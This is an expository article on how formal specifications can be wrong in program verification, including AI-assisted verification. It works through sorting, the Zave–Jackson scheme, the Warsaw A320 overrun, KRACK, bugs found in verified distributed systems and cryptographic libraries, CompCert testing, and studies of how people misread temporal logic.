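# Who checks the specification? Formal specifications in AI-assisted software verification

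## What does a proof about a program establish, and how can its specification be wrong?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact description of what it must do. That description, called a formal specification, is written in a language, such as formal logic, in which every expression has one fixed meaning. A proof covers every input within the specification's scope, while testing shows only how the program behaves on the inputs someone tried. According to *The very idea of program verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948, using a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

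For decades, proving that a program meets its specification took so much labour that few programs had such a proof. AI systems now write many of these proofs, and increasingly they draft the specifications too. A proof shows only that the program and the specification agree. The specification can still fail to express what people wanted, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers.

### A sorting program and its proof

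A requirement is something people want to be true of a program, such as that a sorting program puts a list in order. They usually state it in ordinary words or leave it unstated. Before anyone can prove anything about the program, someone has to turn the requirement into a specification. The most common form has a precondition, which the input is assumed to satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output must then satisfy.

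Programmers write {Q} A {R} to mean that if the precondition Q holds before program A runs, the postcondition R holds afterwards. Meyer's (1985) thesis on software engineering, *Etapes sur le chemin du genie logiciel*, works through many small examples, including a procedure that searches a file for an item. Its precondition is that the file is sorted, and its postcondition is that the answer is "true" exactly when the item appears in the file. If the file is not sorted, any answer satisfies the specification.

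A program that sorts a list of integers needs no precondition, because any such list is a valid input. For input xs and output ys, the postcondition has two clauses: ys is in ascending order, and ys is a rearrangement of xs.

Suppose the program uses insertion sort, which goes through the list from the left and slides each new item back to its place among the items before it. Meyer's general scheme for proving things about loops applies here. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and remains true after each round. Here the invariant is that the first k items are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. Both parts hold at the start, when k is 0 and nothing has moved. Each round puts one more item in its place, which extends the ordered part by one, and sliding items neither adds nor loses any. The loop ends when k reaches the length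 of the list, and the invariant is then the same as the postcondition. The proof must also show that the loop does end. For this, Meyer uses a whole number that shrinks in every round and cannot fall below zero. Here that number can be the count of items still to be placed.

A person could write this argument on half a page, but could also make a mistake in it. In machine-checked verification, the argument is written in the language of a system such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows fixed rules of logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called for this in *Expanding the role of verification in computer science education* (1978). He proposed proving that a program meets its specifications, checking the proof by computer and, as far as possible, having a computer generate the proof as well.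 The checker applies the same test to every proof, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system or a professor wrote it.

There are 2^320 possible lists of ten 32-bit integers, about 2 × 10^96, and testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The proof accepted by the checker covers all of them, and longer lists too.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the sorting program, this includes the specification, the proof checker (checkers have bugs too, as Lean's did in 2026) and any unverified code the program depends on, such as the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. It also includes the environment assumptions, which are statements about hardware, networks, users or the physical world that the proof takes as given, such as that the memory returns the numbers the program stored there.

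An error in a specification often has fewer chances to be found than one in a compiler or proof checker. Thousands of projects share the same compiler or checker, but a specification is often new with each program, and its author may be the only person who ever reads it closely.

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known statement of the difference between verification ("am I building the product right?") and validation ("am I building the right product?"). In these terms, verification compares the program with the specification, which a checker can do. Validation compares the specification with the requirement, and a checker cannot do this because the requirement exists only in people's heads or in loose prose.

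### How a specification of sorting goes wrong

Most people who try to specify sorting for the first time write down only the obvious half, which is that the output list ys is in order (ys[i] ≤ ys[j] for all positions i < j). A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because the empty list has no two items that could be out of order.

Notkin (1999), in *CSE503*, a university course on software engineering, gave his students a version in which the program sorts an array of fixed length N in place, so it cannot return fewer items than it received. A program that ignores the array's contents and writes the numbers 1 to N into it still satisfies the same postcondition.

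The specification must also relate the output to the input. Requiring ys to have the same length as xs is not enough, because [3,1,2] may still become [0,0,0], which is in order and has three items. Requiring instead that ys contain the same set of elements as xs rules out the zeros, but a set ignores repetition, so [2,1,1] may become [1,2]. Even both requirements together allow [2,1,1] to become [1,2,2], which has the right length and the right set but duplicates the wrong number.

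Each of these specifications is too weak, meaning that it accepts some wrong programs. The fix is to require that ys be a rearrangement of xs, so that every value occurs exactly as many times in ys as in xs. Together with "in order", this allows only one output for each input, because the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in xs, then the next smallest, and so on.

That is right for integers, but it may not be right for other data. If the program sorts bank transactions by date, the specification accepts either order for two transactions that fall on the same day. If customers expect those transactions to stay in the order in which they happened, the same specification is too weak. Whether a specification is too weak or too strong depends on what people want from the program.

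A specification can also be too strong, so that it rejects some correct programs. If someone writes "strictly increasing" but means "in order", the specification requires ys[i] < ys[j] for every i < j. Together with the rearrangement clause, this leaves no acceptable output for [2,1,1], since any rearrangement contains two 1s and neither is smaller than the other. No program can meet the specification, and anyone who attempts the proof will get stuck on the first duplicate. Milder cases are harder to notice. If the specification requires ties to keep their original order when nobody needs them to, it rules out heapsort, a standard method that would have worked.

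A sorting specification can both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. If it requires the output to be strictly increasing and to have the same set of elements as the input, then for the input [2,1,1] it accepts [1,2], which is wrong, and rejects [1,1,2], which is correct.

When a specification is too strong, the proof fails or a sensible program doesn't qualify, and someone has to find out why. A specification that is too weak causes no such failure, and the proof often succeeds sooner because there is less to prove. Fixing the first fault can also produce the second. For example, when the proof for "strictly increasing" gets stuck, it is tempting to add a precondition that no two items of the input are equal. The proof then succeeds, but the program no longer has to meet the specification on inputs that violate the precondition, so on [2,1,1] it may return anything.

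A precondition so strong that no input can meet it makes a specification vacuous, meaning that programs satisfy it for a trivial reason. Suppose one clause of a precondition Q requires a list to have fewer than ten items, and another, added later, requires more than a hundred. No list satisfies both. The statement {Q} A {R} applies only to inputs that satisfy Q, so it is true for every program A and every postcondition R, even if A wipes the disk. There is some protection when other verified code calls the program, because whoever verifies the caller has to prove that the precondition holds before the call, and nobody can prove an impossible one. The outermost function of a system lacks this protection because no verified code calls it.

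Postconditions on the output also leave out any behavior the specification's author did not think of as output. The sorting specification above sets no limit on running time, so a program that would take a century to sort a thousand items meets it. It has no clause about secrecy, so a program that sorts the list and sends a copy to a stranger may meet it too, depending on whether the formal language can express such side effects.

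Notkin told his class that every program satisfies an unlimited number of specifications. A reader therefore learns very little from the statement that a program is "formally verified" without reading the specification it was verified against.

### From the program to the world

Sorting is an unusually easy example because the list people care about is inside the computer. Most requirements concern things outside it, such as the dose that reaches a patient. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, built his account of requirements on this observation. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, which is the part of the world the software is meant to affect, as distinct from the machine to be built. It defines a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that gives the programmer enough information to build the machine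 without knowing anything more about the environment.

Jackson and Pamela Zave joined these pieces into a single scheme in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", also of 1997. They wrote it as

K, S ⊢ R

where K is the environment assumptions, S the specification and R the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that one can derive what stands on its right from what stands on its left. A specification is good enough when S, together with true statements about how the world behaves, logically implies what people want. In Zave's own description, the paper shows that where requirements are concerned the environment is not merely the most important thing but the only thing. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a version under the name "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", and the word "validation" is apt: this is the comparison that a proof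 about the program alone leaves out.

If someone writes K and R in a formal language, a checker can test the derivation as it would any other. It cannot determine whether K is true of actual runways or patients, or what the formal terms refer to. Zave and Jackson call the link between a term and what it refers to a designation. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary of their terms for students, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. For example, a formula can contain the symbol "moving", but somebody has to explain in plain language which physical state counts as moving.

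Jackson's best-known illustration is an accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. The aircraft's software withheld reverse thrust until it had evidence that the plane was on the ground, for the good reason that reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic. Jackson's reading of the case, somewhat simplified, goes like this:

- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving along the runway.
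- K, first part: the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- K, second part: the wheels are turning exactly when the plane is moving along the runway.
- S: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when pulses arrive from the wheel sensors.

The derivation is valid. If pulses mean that the wheels are turning, and turning wheels mean that the plane is on the runway, then a program that obeys S delivers R. At Warsaw, the second part of K was false. The wheels skated on a film of water and did not spin up, so the signals indicated that the plane was not moving along the runway when it was. Braking came late, the plane ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died.

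The real logic was more complicated than Jackson's four lines (it also took account of the load on the landing gear), and the crew's handling of the approach contributed to the accident. The system had not been formally verified, but the accident is a useful example of the gap between S and R because the plane would still have overrun the runway if the software had been proved to meet S.

Writing K down might have helped. Anyone who has driven on a flooded road can dispute the claim that "the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway", but only if they can read it. In the program, the claim appears only as a test on a sensor reading. Environment assumptions do for a whole system what a precondition does for a single function. If either does not hold, the guarantee no longer applies, and there is no warning.

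### Does a proof reach the machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer thought the problem went deeper than any particular assumption. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that the notion of program verification rests on using one word in two senses. An algorithm is a logical structure, so its properties can be deduced like theorems in geometry. A program, in the sense of the thing that runs, is a causal model of that structure, meant to make a physical device do something. Finding out how the device will behave requires observation, because deduction can't settle it. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

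Fetzer's argument contradicts some of what enthusiasts had written. McCarthy's 1978 text opens by calling the debugging of programs "a continuing disgrace to anyone who thinks mathematically". If Fetzer is right, it is no disgrace that someone still has to run the program on the actual machine and watch what it does.

Fetzer's argument has less force against verification as its practitioners understood it. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) replied in a joint letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, which had published his article, and denied that an absolute guarantee had ever been the aim. Fetzer insisted in a later online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining disagreement was largely about how to describe the result of verification.

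In Zave and Jackson's scheme, Fetzer's point adds an assumption to K, the domain knowledge: the physical machine executes the program as the programming language's definition specifies. This assumption is empirical, so nobody can prove it, and it is occasionally false, as when a chip has a design fault or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The proof therefore establishes that if the machine behaves as described, the output is right for every input. That is useful because engineers can test the assumption about the machine separately, and every other program run on the same hardware helps test it too. Engineers rely on the strength of steel in much the same way when they calculate the load on a bridge, and the calculation is still worth doing.

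Fetzer's argument also doesn't address errors in the specification. A flawless computer running a program with a flawless proof could still turn [3,1,2] into [0,0,0] if the specification asks only for an ordered list of the right length. Working programmers had complained about specifications before Fetzer wrote. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), also in the *Communications of the ACM*, a programmer with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software reported that he could not recall one instance in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He saw two main kinds of error, bugs in the implementation and errors in the specification, and found specification errors more common for whole systems of programs than for single programs. One person's recollection is thin evidence about software in general, but by then there was also a published case that anyone could examine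 line by line.

### Naur's text formatter

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program with a proof that it was correct. The program laid out a text in lines. The words of the input were separated by blanks or new-line characters, and the specification had three rules: lines could break only at these separators, each line had to be filled as far as possible, and no line could exceed a maximum length, MAXPOS.

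Some years later, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (who later signed the letter against Fetzer) re-examined Naur's program. They were defending testing against the view that only proofs would do, and they collected programs that were wrong despite having come with proofs. They found seven errors in Naur's, some minor and some serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a later article by Meyer. Naur's proof was an argument on paper, so a modern proof checker might well have caught some of the errors. But Goodenough and Gerhart traced part of the trouble to the specification, and if they were right, a checker could not have caught them all.

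If MAXPOS, the maximum line length, is 10 and the input contains the twelve-letter word "verification", no output is acceptable, because the rules forbid both breaking the word and making a line long enough to hold it. The specification is therefore too strong. The rules also do not settle whether two blanks between a pair of words should both be kept when the words share a line.

Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a new specification, still in English but much longer and more careful, and revised it several times. They defined a word and a break between words, and added a special character, ET, to mark the end of the input. They also specified that an overlong word causes an error exit, which sets a variable called Alarm to TRUE. Up to that point, the output must contain the same words as the input, with each break reduced to a single character, as many words as possible on every line,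 and no line longer than MAXPOS.

Bertrand Meyer chose to analyze this text in "On Formalism in Specifications" (*IEEE Software*, 1985) because it was so careful. He listed seven "sins" that people commit when they write specifications in ordinary language, and found six of them in Goodenough and Gerhart's few paragraphs. Some mainly inconvenience the reader. Noise is text that carries no information about the problem, and a forward reference is the use of a term before its definition, as when the text uses ET three times before defining it. The other sins affect which programs satisfy the specification.

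Silence is a feature of the problem that the specification doesn't cover. The specification gives the value of Alarm when a word is too long, but not when there is no error. A program that formats an error-free text correctly but leaves Alarm set to TRUE therefore satisfies the specification. The specification is too weak, in the same way as the sorting specifications that left out the input.

Overspecification is the presence of features that belong to one possible solution and not to the problem. Meyer considered the character ET an example. Notkin, who used the same text in his course, traced ET to Algol 60, the language Naur used, which had no way to detect the end of a file. Because the specification requires ET, a program that reads ordinary files does not satisfy it, however well it formats them. The program also cannot take its own output as input, because the output does not end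 with ET, although one would expect to be able to format text that is already formatted. The variable Alarm is a similar case, since it excludes programs that report the error in another way.

Meyer's most disputable finding is that the text contradicts itself. The input is a stream of characters in one sentence and a sequence of words in another, and these are different kinds of object. A reader who commented on the 2016 summary objected that the text only lets the input be "viewed as" a sequence of words, which contradicts nothing. That is a fair point about the English, but a formal language has no equivalent of "viewed as". The specification's author has to define a function that takes a list of characters and returns a list of words, and the function has to return some result for a text that begins with five blanks.

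A text is ambiguous if a reader can interpret it in at least two ways. The output must be correct "up to the point of error", and for an overlong word that point could be the end of the last acceptable word or the character at which the word becomes too long. Notkin adds an example in which the uncertainty may be deliberate. With MAXPOS at 10, the text "Who What When" fits on two lines if it breaks after either "Who" or "What", and he counts both layouts as legitimate. A specification that accepts both is right if the person who wanted the program is happy with either, but too weak if that person had one of them in mind. A reader can't tell from the text which is the case and has to ask that person.

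Meyer's remedy was to write the specification in mathematics first, then write a new, short, readable English description from it, leaving the fine points to the formulas. Another reader who commented on the 2016 summary doubted that it was wise to keep two documents that ought to agree, because many people will skip the mathematics and build from the English without noticing its ambiguities. That danger is real, and it grows when different people write the formulas and the English.

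The better evidence for Meyer's view is what happens during the translation, called formalisation. His thesis specifies a system for sharing files between computers. The operations in the informal draft included "copy", which copies a shared file, and "take", which copies it and also reserves it for one user. To write the formal conditions under which each operation may run, Meyer had to decide whether a user may copy a file that another user has reserved, which the draft had not addressed. He chose to allow it, but to forbid any copy that would overwrite a reserved file. He had to make this choice to complete the formal specification, but nothing in the notation favoured either answer, since a system that refused to copy files reserved by other users would have been just as easy to specify.

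## When verified systems have failed, was the specification at fault?

Naur's formatter had mistakes in both its proof and its specification, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a proof is correct. Binary search is a better test, because its textbook proof has no logical errors and the program still failed.

### Binary search

Binary search looks for an item in a sorted array. It compares the item with the middle element, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* uses it to teach programmers how to reason about loops. The specification is essentially the one Meyer used for searching a file, and it is correct. The invariant is that if the item is in the array, it lies between the positions low and high. Each round sets mid to their average, rounded down, so mid always lies between them.

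Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in a 2006 post on Google's research blog that his version and Bentley's shared an error in the line `mid = (low + high) / 2`. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,300,000,000, their sum wraps around to −1,794,967,296, so mid is negative. When the program uses mid as an array index, Java stops with an error, while a C program may read whatever is in memory there. The bug was in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

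Bentley's proof treats low and high as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The failure was therefore in an environment assumption, which was harmless at first. The sum low + high can overflow only if the array has more than about a billion items, and nobody had arrays of that size in the 1980s. The assumption became false in practice as computer memories grew, even though nobody had changed the program or the proof.

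A proof system that models 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the problem, because it would have required a proof that low + high fits in 32 bits, and nothing in the program guarantees that. The programmer would then have had to either add a precondition on the length of the array or compute low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high.

### A Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh session key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and sends the fourth message as an acknowledgement. From then on, it encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number, called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. Installing the key resets the packet number to its starting value.

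In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that, in Wi-Fi's four-way handshake, the session key stays secret and each side is talking to the party it thinks it is. In 2017, when the handshake was 14 years old and had no known attacks, Vanhoef and Piessens described one in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. It became known as KRACK.

The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point receives no reply to its third message, so it sends it again, as the standard requires. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number, so its next packets reuse nonces. WPA2 normally encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which depends only on the key and the nonce. Two packets with the same key and nonce use the same stream, so an attacker who combines the encrypted packets cancels it out. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet,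 they can read the other.

Both proved statements remain true during the attack, since the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that the proof's model did not include key installation, so it could not express the condition that a device installs each key only once. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the requirement R is that outsiders can't read the traffic. Secrecy of the key implies R only if nonces never repeat, and nobody had proved that they don't.

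The specification reasonably described what a key exchange should achieve, but it was too weak for what Wi-Fi users wanted. One could equally say that the proof stopped one step too early. Windows and Apple's iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they departed from the standard and did not accept the repeated third message.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Famous failures are a poor guide to where verified systems usually go wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked systematically for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages get lost.

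IronFleet and Verdi aimed to prove linearizability, which means that a group of computers answers as if it were a single machine handling one request at a time. Chapar aimed to prove a weaker property, causal consistency. For example, if one user posts a question and another replies, nobody who has read the reply should then find the question missing.

Fonseca's team read the code, specifications and documentation, listed the assumptions each system seemed to depend on, and tried to violate them. They built a tool that reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate.

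"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. It lists 11 in the shim layer (the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk), 3 in the verification tools, and 2 in specifications.

The shim-layer bugs are mostly ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's server was written as if one read from a network connection would always return a whole request, so it crashed when it received part of one. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which can deliver a packet twice. A server that received an old update a second time applied it again, which could overwrite a newer value.

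Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model says. They are right, which shows that the same fault can count as either a bug in unverified code or a false assumption about the environment.

One of the 11 shim-layer bugs was a crash in code generated from a verified function. The function ran out of stack memory on the leading server when another Verdi server recovered after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. Verdi's proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed, much as the sorting specification set no limit on running time.

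The worst tool bug could make IronFleet's build program report that any program had passed verification, even one that asserted "false". The build program read the verifier's output only as far as the summary line, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because IronFleet's distribution paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. Fonseca's team found no fault in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

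The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. If a client asks the system to add one to a counter and gets no answer, it sends the request again, and the counter should still go up by only one. IronFleet's program ensured this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca's team disabled the protection by changing seven lines of the program, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about the gap and that linearizability, as they understood it, doesn't include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code saying so.

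In Chapar, an example client program was supposed to check that if a post reads "Uploaded", the photo is there. It instead checked that the post was non-empty, which the program had just established, so the check could never fail. Neither of the two specification bugs made a system return a wrong result as it stood, but both would have let a faulty version pass.

For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the deployed systems have far more features and users. Still, a plausible explanation for the contrast is that a coding mistake alone can break a property of unverified code, whereas breaking a proved property also takes a mistake in the specification or the tools that hides the coding mistake.

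### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library in the programming language Rust from Cryspen, a company that Karthikeyan Bhargavan co-founded. For newer algorithms, its developers write ordinary Rust, and a tool called hax translates the code into F*, a language for writing proofs. F* can then check the translated code against a mathematical specification. Only some of the library's modules have such proofs.

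In February 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), published a set of bugs in Cryspen's libraries and objected to the phrase "highest level of assurance" in the company's marketing. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) now counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One of these nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs silently overflows to zero, an arithmetic error like the binary search bug, and the program then reuses nonces, as in KRACK.

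Some of the evidence is in public vulnerability records. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) lists fixes for a duplicated step in key generation, a faulty check on secret keys, and a crash where the program should have reported an error.

The other four vulnerabilities are in specifications and proofs. Two are errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes both errors in enough detail to be checked.

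**The rounding constant.** ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To save space, the sender compresses each number to d bits by multiplying it by 2^d/3329 and rounding. The receiver decompresses it by multiplying by 3329/2^d and rounding again. To round a fraction to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the denominator to the numerator, divides, and drops the remainder. In compression the denominator is 3329, so the number to add is 1664. In decompression it is 2^d, so the number to add is 2^(d−1). Cryspen's specification added 1664 in both:

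- standard: decompress(x) = (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down
- specification: decompress(x) = (3329x + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down

For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. The effect is worst for the bits of the message, where d = 1. A 0 should decompress to 0, but in the specification it becomes 832, one below the smallest value that compresses to 1. Because ML-KEM adds random noise to every message, a program written to this specification could not reliably recover the message. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the disagreement when it claims that the two formulas differ on every input at all five values of d that it lists. At d = 11, they differ on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

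**The missing transform.** ML-KEM also multiplies polynomials with 256 coefficients. This is slow to do directly, so programs first apply the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform that turns each polynomial into a different list of 256 numbers. Multiplication is fast in that form, but the result must go through the inverse transform before anyone can add it to an ordinary polynomial. The standard computes one part of the encrypted message, v, by this rule:

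v = NTT⁻¹(product) + noise + message

The specification left out the inverse transform, NTT⁻¹, and added the transformed product directly to the noise and the message. The sum has no useful meaning, like adding a song's frequencies to its volume at each moment. The same file applies the inverse transform correctly two lines earlier, for the other part of the encrypted message, and again in the rules for decryption.

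The Rust program was right in both places, so neither error gave a user a wrong result. Nobody could have proved that the program matched the specification, because the two compute different things. An attempt would have got stuck and exposed the errors. But Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the proof for this module without checking it, while the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified. The errors had been there since the first version of the specification file, in August 2024. Symbolic Software argues that even a complete set of proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. That could not have happened with this program, but someone who wrote new code to match the specification could have finished the proof, and the code would have been wrong.

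One of the remaining two vulnerabilities is a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. F* had not checked this lemma either. The other vulnerability is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.

Bhargavan (2026) replied to the first set of bugs a week after they were published, in a post on Cryspen's website titled *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He accepted the blame for the platform bug, which was in a code path that his own test machines never ran. He argued that bugs in verified projects keep turning up in the unverified parts, and wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". The post predates Symbolic Software's account of the two ML-KEM errors, so it doesn't cover them, and no later title on Cryspen's blog refers to them.

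His sentence is defensible if "verified code" means only the Rust program, but anyone who relies on a proof also relies on its specification. His statement that every change must "reverify all the code" before it enters the repository is harder to defend. Symbolic Software reports that the default settings skip the slow modules and that none of the repository's automated checks turn those modules on.

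Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped to build. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists Firefox and the Linux kernel among its users. HACL* consists of about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified F*, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C, just over 1% of the total. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example on types of machine that the developers had not tested, but Bhargavan gave no total for these bugs.

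Both sides have money at stake. Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic code, such as the one in its *2PC-MPC in Rust*. It has also released a competitor to hpke-rs and advertises its own library as faster in 43 of 62 benchmarks. Cryspen develops hax, and the company's *EIC Transition Project* describes a grant-funded product for developers who work with AI coding agents. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that the company moved its cryptographic libraries to a spin-off in June 2026. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq. These interests matter for questions such as whether the marketing misled anyone, but they don't affect the rounding error, which a reader can confirm with a calculator.

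Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though he thinks the two projects manage them differently. In a follow-up, *Verification Facade* (2026), he built five examples of insecure Rust code that hax translates into F* without a warning, so the translator is part of the trusted base as well.

### Random testing of a verified compiler

The strongest evidence for verification comes from CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved that the program it produces has the behaviour defined by the C source. In 2011 the proof covered the passes that transform and optimize a program, but not all of the front end, which reads and interprets the source text.

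That year Xuejun Yang and colleagues published "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers". They had built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their output. If one version printed something different from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the project tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

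Yang's team traced six CompCert bugs to the unverified front end. In one, the front end assigned the wrong type to a comparison, and the compiled program returned 0 where it should have returned 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that the hardware stores in 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such instructions, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. The missing limit was still a specification error, because CompCert's theorem relies on the description of the processor being correct.

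Yang's team found errors in the optimizing passes of every compiler except CompCert. They tested CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it silently produced wrong code. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers, so it has fewer opportunities to go wrong, but that is unlikely to explain why they found no such errors. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front-end rules responsible.

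### Counting the causes

| Case | Theorem | What went wrong | Part of the trusted base at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | The search is correct if integers have no upper limit | The sum of two positions overflowed | Environment assumption |
| Wi-Fi handshake | The key stays secret and both sides are genuine | Devices installed the same key twice | Specification (too weak) |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | The copies of the data stay consistent | 16 bugs | Unverified code 11, tools 3, specification 2 |
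| libcrux and hpke-rs | Some modules match their mathematical specifications | 13 vulnerabilities | Unverified code 9, specification 3, unchecked false lemma 1 |
| HACL* | The code matches its mathematical specifications | Several bugs in nine years | Mostly unverified C; specification twice |
| CompCert | The compiled program behaves like the source | 11 bugs | Mostly the unverified front end; also the description of the processor |

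Only Fonseca's team and Kobeissi sorted a full list of bugs by cause. Of the 29 bugs they reported, the specification was wrong in 5, about one in six, and the failing part was outside the proof in 20. The other 4 were faults in tools or in a proof that nobody had checked. So the specification was usually not at fault, at least among the bugs people found.

These proportions are not failure rates, because neither study has a denominator such as the number of specifications written or the hours the systems ran. The investigators also chose where to look. Fonseca's team concentrated on source code and specifications and says it may have missed bugs elsewhere, while Kobeissi studied the libraries of a company whose claims he disputed.

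Specification errors are probably undercounted because a specification that is too weak does not attract attention the way a crash in unverified code does. Fonseca's team had to deliberately break IronFleet to demonstrate the gap in its specification, and they admit that the gap was not obvious to them at first. Counting also gives every error the same weight. The two specification bugs that Fonseca's team reported and the two in ML-KEM harmed no users, but the omission in the Wi-Fi proof left a flaw undetected in a handshake that phones and laptops used every day.

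A list of failures also leaves out the bugs that verification prevented. Apple, for instance, verified its ML-DSA code against the official standard and says it found a missing step that could have produced incorrect output in rare cases (Help Net Security, *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source*, 2026). Apple says conventional testing would probably have missed the error, and it fixed the code before any customer received it.

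## Can people tell whether a formal specification says what they mean?

The two errors in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM stayed in a public file for well over a year. Anyone who relies on people to check specifications assumes that a careful reader will notice such errors. Few researchers have tested this assumption, and most of their experiments involve temporal logics, formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time.

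### Misreadings of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of moments, and adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to specify hardware, software and the movements of robots. Suppose a panel has coloured lights, and someone writes this formula about it:

Red until Blue

The formula is true if the blue light comes on at some moment and the red light is on at every moment before then. People often mistakenly think it is also true if red stays on forever and blue never comes on. The everyday use of "until" encourages this mistake, because someone who says "wait here until I call" has not promised to call. An engineer who makes the mistake might specify a phone's lock screen as "locked until code entered". That specification is too strong, because a phone violates it if the owner never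 enters the code, even if the lock works.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found this mistake in about half of a class of 57 students and in most of a later group of 11. They began the study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The team first drew up a list of likely mistakes from the answers of 90 students, then asked three more groups to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, put similar questions to 24 people, most of them attending a research symposium on temporal logic. It also covered a version of LTL for runs that end.

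| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without it applies only to the first moment of the run. For example, suppose someone wants a train's engine to be off whenever the door is open. The formula "door open implies engine off" only rules out runs that start with the door open and the engine on. People reading formulas made a similar mistake, taking a formula about the first moment to apply at all times.

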